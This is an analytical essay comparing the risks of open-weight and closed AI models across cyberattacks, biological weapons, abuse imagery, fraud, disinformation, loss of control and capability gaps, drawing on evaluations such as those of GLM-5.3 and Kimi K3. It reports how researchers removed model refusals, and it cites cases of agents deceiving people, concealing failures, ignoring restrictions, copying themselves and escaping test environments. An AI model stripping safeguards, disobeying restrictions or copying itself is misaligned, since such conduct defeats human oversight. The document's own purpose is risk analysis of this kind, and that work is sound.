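Publishing weights also helps people find and study risks, protect private information and defend themselves. The evidence for these benefits varies.

Independent testers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot block their accounts or change the model halfway through a study. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concludes that this makes someone more likely to find harmful flaws but does not guarantee it. This caution seems right. Researchers took a close interest in DeepSeek R1 because it was among the most capable open models, but few people will examine a little-known model carefully.

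Attackers can also benefit from such tests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) describes an attack that researchers developed on two open models, which also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing one model can therefore expose weaknesses in others. The companies could at least improve their defences after learning of the attack.

Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. Researchers need to look inside a model and change it to find out how it represents a concept internally, or how easily someone can remove its safeguards. This doesn't always require publication, because a developer could give selected researchers access to a closed model's weights. Publication also gives access to people the developer would not have chosen or would never have heard of.

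Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists who want to trace a model's bias to its source need the training data as well as the weights. Research with the weights can help people both understand safeguards and remove them. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues studied how refusals work inside models. Their findings helped explain why refusals are fragile, but also provided the scientific basis for a common way of removing them. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models.

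Privacy is the most certain benefit, because a hospital that runs the model locally can keep patients' records in-house. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its closed model o3 on a test of health conversations, so the hospital might not have to accept much worse answers. It would still have to secure its own computers, and the benefit is smaller if it pays another company to run the model. Attackers get the same privacy, and a developer cannot prevent this while still offering it to hospitals.

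Open models can also make defenders less dependent on one supplier. The main evidence is Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2. The safety report's chapter on open models does not discuss this benefit, but the Singapore Consensus lists fewer single points of failure as one of their advantages.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that one flaw can affect thousands of products if they all depend on the same model, so it may help if companies customise their models in different ways. But those companies may all start from the same popular open model and inherit its flaws. Nobody has shown that open models make such shared failures rarer overall.

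Bengio and colleagues judge that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For more capable models, the benefits remain and may even grow, but the possible harm grows too.

### What still limits misuse

Not everyone can run a published model. The most capable open models still need expensive servers, and running thousands of scams at once takes more computing power than running one. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers. People who can't afford the hardware can rent it, though the rental company may then know who they are.

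Lack of skill is less of an obstacle to misuse than it was. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder than removing certain safeguards, because it takes suitable data, computing power and technical expertise. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supports this for hacking, where extensive retraining made almost no difference to the model's scores. But this difficulty offers less protection when a model already has the ability. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Using a stolen password or selling stolen data still takes skills that an altered model does not automatically provide.

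The companies that run open models for customers can restore some of the lost safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a model can run:

- A company that offers open models through an API knows which models its customers use and can apply most of a closed provider's controls.
- A company that rents out general-purpose servers knows who pays for them but may not know what they run.
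- On a user's own computer, nobody else sees anything.

Developers could arrange with the first kind of company to watch for misuse of their models. This would catch people who value convenience, but careful attackers would go elsewhere. Some companies also have little interest in adding safeguards. 10a Labs describes one that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it.

Sites that distribute model files can make altered models harder to find. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions were still available a month later. The company did not explain the difference. Its rules are also harder to apply to a model that answers every request,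 since its developer may not have designed it for crime.

Copies make a model harder to remove from a site. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one prolific uploader's 192 original models, an average of more than nine each. If a site has an 80% chance of finding and removing any given copy, independently of the others, it has only about an 11% chance of removing all ten copies of a model. Even then, people who have already downloaded the model can upload it again or share it elsewhere.

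Removal can still be worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the stripped model to everyone is different.

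## Comparing the risks one by one

A model that has already been altered helps with some crimes more than others. Making sexual pictures of a classmate takes little more than downloading the model, but a person trying to steal from a bank by hacking it would still have to do most of the work. An overall judgment of open or closed models would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to compare them risk by risk.

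### Difference in kind and difference in degree

A pathway is the series of steps by which a model contributes to a harm. For a given risk, open and closed models differ in kind if one has a pathway that the other lacks, and in degree if both have the pathway but the harm is more likely or larger with one.

Open and closed models both carry the risk of fraudulent emails, though to different degrees, because a fraudster can alter an open model or hide the purpose of the email from a closed one. An unannounced update can break a hospital's software if the hospital uses a closed model through an API, but this risk doesn't exist for a copy that the hospital runs itself.

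The result depends on how finely one describes the steps. For example, only someone with the weights can edit out a model's refusals. If that counted as a separate pathway, nearly every form of misuse would differ in kind between open and closed models, and the test would be useless. A better approach is to describe each step by what the person obtains, such as a working attack program, and then ask whether the other form of release could also have supplied it.

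Distinguishing differences in kind from differences in degree helps in choosing a response. Changing the form of release closes the pathway to harm if the difference is one of kind, but only makes the harm rarer or smaller if it is one of degree. The distinction doesn't measure the size of the difference, since a difference in degree can be a factor of a thousand and a difference in kind can be trivial.

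### Cyberattacks and the dispute over GLM-5.3

Attackers have used closed models for serious break-ins, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, so the main pathway to harm exists for both open and closed models. The size of the difference in risk became a public dispute after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On one test of finding known flaws, the model scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of further safety testing.

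On 29 September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had kept from the public in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, and that its lax safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers. They got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, partly because some require access that a closed provider does not give.

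Two other organisations tested the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment on 17 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) presented CAISI's figures alongside Anthropic's. The security research firm Irregular followed in October, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

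| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | The same browser benchmark, scored differently | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
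| Irregular | Attacks in several stages on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look nearly equal to the model Anthropic compared it with, and CAISI's make it look far behind. This is partly because Anthropic counted complete attacks per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Anthropic's comparison was also with its own model from April, while CAISI's was with the best American score. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US models, which is roughly the time between April and mid-August, so the two assessments agree more than they seem to.

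In both evaluations, the American models ran without their safeguards. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them, and a comparison of the latter might reverse the ranking. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Running the model, which has 320 billion weights, would then require data-centre hardware, but the user could rent it.

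Tests on known flaws cannot show whether a model finds new ones, so one of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

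Irregular found a reason to be careful with some test scores when it planted flaws in open source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memory is a less likely explanation for the browser flaws, since nobody had reported them before.

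Few replies to Anthropic disputed its measurements. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits if people conclude that closed models are better. Anthropic also wrote that GLM-5.3 came "without meaningful safeguards", but did not mention the two-week delay. Vonk thinks both companies may be right, because the safeguards Z.ai added in those weeks were easy to remove.

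Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, challenged the prediction of harm, seeing little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert argued that even a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends instead of causing a disaster, and that the world would have been more or less fine. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab followed, known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it", and was unsure whether "fine" was the right word, except for readers who already expected a difficult period.

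Neither month settles the question. A report of a flaw means only that someone found it, often someone who wants it fixed. Lambert did not trace the October wave to any open model. If attackers were running GLM-5.3 on their own computers, investigators might not find out for a long time.

British data suggest that most attackers do not yet need such a model. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports the National Cyber Security Centre's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Even state-backed attackers mostly exploited known flaws and did not rely on autonomous AI. This supports Lambert's view of the present but is less reassuring about the future, because GLM-5.3 can exploit known flaws for the price of a meal.

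### When access to hacking tools helps defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai launched a service that searches code for flaws alongside the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open models with leading hacking skills.

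Whether Z.ai or Brockman is right depends on the stage a flaw has reached. Before anyone knows about it, the software's maintainers have an advantage because they know their own code, can search all of it before publishing, and can fix what they find without telling anyone. Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos, and Fasano and colleagues credit those defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. An open model extends this advantage to maintainers no company would have selected, but attackers get the model on the same day.

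Attackers gain more once a fix becomes public, because anyone can study the changed code to work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until they install the new version. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between a fix and its release for Firefox, which updates itself and is close to the best case for defenders. Business software typically takes many weeks or months.

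Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack. Firefox users would usually have been safe by then, while a company that took 60 days to update would have been exposed for 30. If a model cuts the attacker's time to one day, Firefox users are exposed for 18 days and the company for 59. Giving defenders the same model helps less at this stage, because they spend most of their time testing, distributing and installing the fix.

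Wide access therefore favours defenders when software has active maintainers and updates itself quickly. It favours attackers when nobody maintains the software any more, when a hospital cannot switch off a machine to update it, or when a small organisation has no security staff. Over several years, defenders could gain the advantage by removing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. The months just after a capable model appears are more dangerous because attackers can use it immediately and many defenders cannot.

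### Biological weapons

People who worry about AI and biological weapons usually imagine a language model advising someone in a laboratory. Open and closed models can both give such advice, so their risks differ only in degree. Only the provider of a closed model can ensure that a filter on biology questions stays on.

Specialised biological models have another possible pathway to harm. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data so that it would perform poorly on them. In 2025 other researchers restored some of the missing ability with further training. A provider that kept the weights private could have refused to run that training, so the risks of open and closed models differ in kind here. Predicting a virus's properties is still far from making one, and nobody has shown that this pathway has led to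 harm.

The results of recent uplift studies depend on what they measured. On a virology test that SecureBio published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

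In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a larger trial, in which 153 novices did hands-on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in building a virus but were harmless. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

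The results fit together if models help more with knowledge and planning than with skilled manual work. All of these studies used models from 2025, and newer models may be better at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment. The participants also mostly worked alone. A small team with laboratory skills might gain more from advice, or need it less.

Amodei's argument that attack may outpace defence in biology concerns future models. In the statement for Anthropic, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case. The programme's history suggests that design takes up little of that time. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in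 December, so a model that could design vaccines instantly would have saved only those two days.

But attackers must also obtain materials, grow the virus and keep it stable, and most of Active Site's novices failed at much easier tasks. Attack outpaces defence only if a model removes the obstacles that stop attackers. A better model helps them a great deal if they mainly lack knowledge, but much less if they mainly lack practice at the laboratory bench, at least until robots or commercial laboratories can do the work.

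Some biological defences can be updated as quickly as software. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA use programs to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that some of these programs missed them, and told the programs' makers before publishing the result in 2025. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Wide access to models favours defenders where they can find and close gaps like this in advance, but it favours attackers once a pathogen is spreading, because people then need vaccines, masks and hospital beds, which a model can't supply.

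### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

Harm from open models has been easiest to document for sexual images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and helps remove images of child sexual abuse, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF also confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

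These figures count what analysts found, so better searching may explain part of the rise, but an increase of more than 250 times is too large for that to be the main reason. The counts also don't show which model made each image. The evidence for a link to open models is that offenders discussed adapting the open image generator Stable Diffusion and shared the results. The IWF found versions fine-tuned on images of real victims, including a girl whom police had rescued years earlier. Anyone who downloaded the version trained on her images could make new abuse images of her.

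By the test used here, that is a difference in kind. A closed provider that received such images for fine-tuning would have illegal material on its computers, and could refuse the job and report the customer. Nobody can do this when offenders train the model at home.

Sexual images of adults who have not consented used to look like a similar case, because users had to fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Newer image models can make these images by editing a single photograph, and Grok did this for anyone who asked. Closed services can therefore produce the same images, so the risks from open and closed models now differ in degree. A closed provider can block the images for all its users, but many operators of websites that offer to undress people in photographs don't want to. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received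 more than 200 million visits in six months. The complaint described how people had adapted open image models for this purpose. Users of these sites only have to upload a photograph, so they don't need the skills or hardware to run an open model themselves.

### Fraud and disinformation

A fraudster can get useful help from a closed model because a dishonest email may look just like an honest one. In a 2024 experiment on 101 people, Harvard researchers and their colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to research the participants online and write personalised phishing emails. 54% of recipients clicked on the link in these emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail.

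If closed models already write fraudulent emails, removing an open model's refusals does little to improve the quality of each email. It matters more for volume, because a closed provider can notice when one account generates thousands of similar messages, but no provider monitors a model running on the fraudster's own computer. How much extra fraud this causes is unknown, since victims rarely learn which model, if any, was used to write the email.

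For disinformation, there is at least evidence that some operators have chosen open models. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of more than 300 fake news sites, was running its own altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 instead of using Western AI services. Running its own models protects the network from account bans. This evidence doesn't show that the articles persuaded anyone, and the number of sites is a poor measure of readership.

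Fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive, as a study in *Science* showed in December 2025. The researchers had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made some models as much as 51% more persuasive, and brought a small open model to about the level of GPT-4o. Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. A propagandist could train an open model this way without anyone's permission. Closed models can be persuasive too, so the difference is again one of degree.

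Propagandists who run an open model can also leave out watermarks and other labels. Tse and colleagues warn that this makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise false content and trace it. Labels from closed services are also easily lost, often by accident, so labels offer limited protection with either kind of model.

### Accidents and shared flaws

If a thousand products depend on one model and it has a serious flaw, all of them have the flaw. If they are split evenly among ten models, the average number of flawed products may stay the same, but all thousand are far less likely to fail together. Tse and colleagues list such linked failures as a risk of open models, because so many products are built on a few of them. The most popular closed models pose the same risk, since many products depend on them too.

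The developer of an open model has to persuade everyone who runs it to install a fix. A closed provider can update the model for all its customers at once, but a faulty update can also reach all of them at once. A similar failure happened outside AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers who had not yet received the update were unaffected. Similarly, errors in a new version of an open model don't affect existing copies, but those copies also keep any errors the new version fixes.

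Both pathways exist for open and closed models, and nobody has counted accidents in a way that would allow a comparison. A closed model is probably safer when a fault appears only after release, provided the provider notices it and acts. People who control their own copy are better off when an update introduces the fault.

### The disagreement about loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that it does, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai co-wrote their framework and publishes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incidents known so far mostly support the conclusion.

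The clearest cases of models acting against their developers' intentions, such as the attack on Hugging Face, came from closed models at American companies. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control. But WIRED's August story on GLM-5.3, which ChinaTechNews reposted, mentioned independent security researchers who had seen agents escape from test environments, and linked to a case involving the open model Kimi K3.

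Amodei's statement for Anthropic takes the other side, listing serious alignment problems among the dangers that may be greater with open weights. OpenAI could restrict access to the model that attacked Hugging Face, but if thousands of people had held copies, someone would have had to find and stop each copy.

An open model could also spread more easily. An agent based on a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run elsewhere, but one based on an open model could simply download them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University told agents based on open models from Meta and Alibaba to copy themselves, and the agents succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. They did so on computers the researchers had provided, which is much easier than finding a machine on the internet, paying for it and avoiding notice. Still, this is a difference in kind, because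 only an agent based on an open model can get its weights without stealing them.

Ordinary users could contribute too. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. According to Pogorelec, Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more autonomy. Each operator of an open model decides how much of this testing to do, and some will do none.

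Open models also help outside researchers study the problem, and Tse and colleagues are right about the lack of incidents. But that lack is a weaker reason to leave the risk out than it seems, because open models were less capable until recently and nobody monitors most copies of them. If future models can survive and spread by themselves, being unable to recall them will matter much more than it does now. It would be safer to include the risk and mark the evidence as weak.

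### Risks that weigh more on closed models

Keeping weights secret can help a company or government gain power over everyone else. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers preventing such concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an extreme case. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might not need it.

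Publishing a comparable model would end the exclusive access, which is why this counts as a difference in kind. It would not make everyone equally powerful, because an organisation with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of the same model than a university with 100. Nor would it stop another developer from training a stronger model in secret. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could do this for its army and security services, and considers it irrelevant whether that state's other models are open. The most dangerous system in that scenario is closed, but American companies could not prevent it by publishing their own weights, and doing so might even help the state catch up.

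Other risks come from having someone else run the model. A company that uses an open model through a hosting service also faces these risks, although it can switch to another host or run the model itself.

One risk of using a hosted model is that the service gets worse without the customer knowing. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. The first initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change it affected 16% in the worst hour. Customers complained for weeks that the answers seemed worse, but they could not inspect the system and had to wait for Anthropic to find the causes and publish an explanation. People who run their own copy of a model can at least compare it with an earlier copy. Hosts of open models make such mistakes too. In September 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot began publishing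 comparisons of companies that hosted its Kimi K2 model, because some hosts' versions performed noticeably worse than its own.

A provider can also cut customers off. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the programming company Windsurf less than a week's notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude models. PulseAugur's *US restricts Anthropic's 'Mythos-class' AI, Zhipu AI releases open-weight GLM-5.2* reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked API access to Anthropic's most advanced model without warning, though PulseAugur is an automated news digest, so its account needs caution. A business that depends on a remote service can lose it because of a commercial dispute, a government order or a technical failure. A business that stores the weights on its own computers can still have those computers break down, but nobody can withdraw the weights remotely.

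Users' data is at risk wherever a provider stores it. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so people could keep their chats out of that database by running the models on their own computers, but this did not protect those who used DeepSeek's own service.

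The table compares an open model that people run themselves with a closed one that they use through its provider. The last column rates the evidence that the two differ, and this evidence can be weak even where the harm is certain.

| Risk | Which is riskier | Kind or degree | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Open | Degree | Strong on weaker safeguards, weak on added harm |
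| Advice on biological weapons | Open | Degree | Moderate on weaker safeguards, none on added harm |
| Restoring skills left out of biological models | Open | Kind | Moderate that it is possible, none on harm |
| Abuse images from models trained on real children | Open | Kind | Strong, with identified victims |
| Sexual images of non-consenting adults | Open, but closed services can do the same | Degree | Strong on harm, moderate on the difference |
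| Fraud | Open, probably by a little | Degree | Weak |
| Disinformation | Open | Degree | Moderate on use, weak on effects |
| Accidents and shared flaws | About the same overall | Degree | Weak |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Kind, for copying and recall | Weak |
| Concentrated power | Closed | Kind, for exclusive access | Mostly argument |
| Hidden failures | Closed | Degree | Moderate, from individual cases |
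| Sudden loss of service | Closed | Kind | Strong that it happens, weak on total harm |
| Exposure of users' data by a provider | Closed | Kind | Strong, from documented leaks |

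## Estimating how long closed release delays wide availability

Keeping a capable hacking model closed makes attacks harder only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Closed release would come close to lasting prevention if the gap were ten years, but it mainly gives people time to prepare if the gap is a few months.

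Researchers estimate the delay by giving an open model and several closed ones the same tests. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open one, then count the months between the two release dates.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

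The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. A person with a technical background but little security knowledge could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

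The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when it was released.

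AISI concluded that the gap was 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro is able to succeed and nobody notices the failures. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running a private copy may differ.

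AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there were fewer of them, and because it could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

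### American and independent estimates

CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, finished testing GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a gap of four months. CAISI rated the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

CAISI did not compare models one task at a time. It used item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

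p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results. This allows comparison of models given different tests, but a single ability score doesn't show what each model is good at.

GLM-5.2 was uneven in this way. It answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, about the same as Opus 4.8. On a private programming test, which developers cannot prepare for, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the private test.

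The two governments' results agree most closely where their tests were most alike. CAISI's hacking tests were separate puzzles and exploits, much like AISI's narrow tasks, and the gap was four months in both. CAISI did not include a long attack on a simulated network, where AISI found the larger gap.

Other estimates vary more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many public tests into one index. On this index, the best open models were an average of four months behind closed models between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The general gap therefore grew slightly, while the gap AISI measured in hacking shrank. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the gap was six months.

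Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for hacking alone and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI had put the same model about four months behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI's estimate for narrow hacking tasks was five months. With this much variation, a change of a month or two in a published estimate may come from the choice of tests.

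### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI had said it would also test Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, once the weights were public. AISI and CAISI tested the model before then and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

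Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits. On 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The assessment was preliminary and did not express this gap in months. Similarly, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported clear progress over GLM-5.2 but no verified solution on the firm's hardest set of tasks.

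Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed much of this deficit. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest range. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are close. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

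| Tester | Open model | What the test covered | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | 4 months to its launch, 5 to its weights |

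### What sets the gap

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and American companies have more of it than Chinese companies. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China has neither the most advanced chips nor enough data to compete at the frontier.

Matching an existing model takes less computing than building it did. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, though this figure is speculative because OpenAI has not published one. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, an open model. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive part of its training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further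 training the model it already had, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Published research shortens the delay because later developers can skip experiments others have already done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining its own training method, which other developers could then use.

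Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is another shortcut. The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment.

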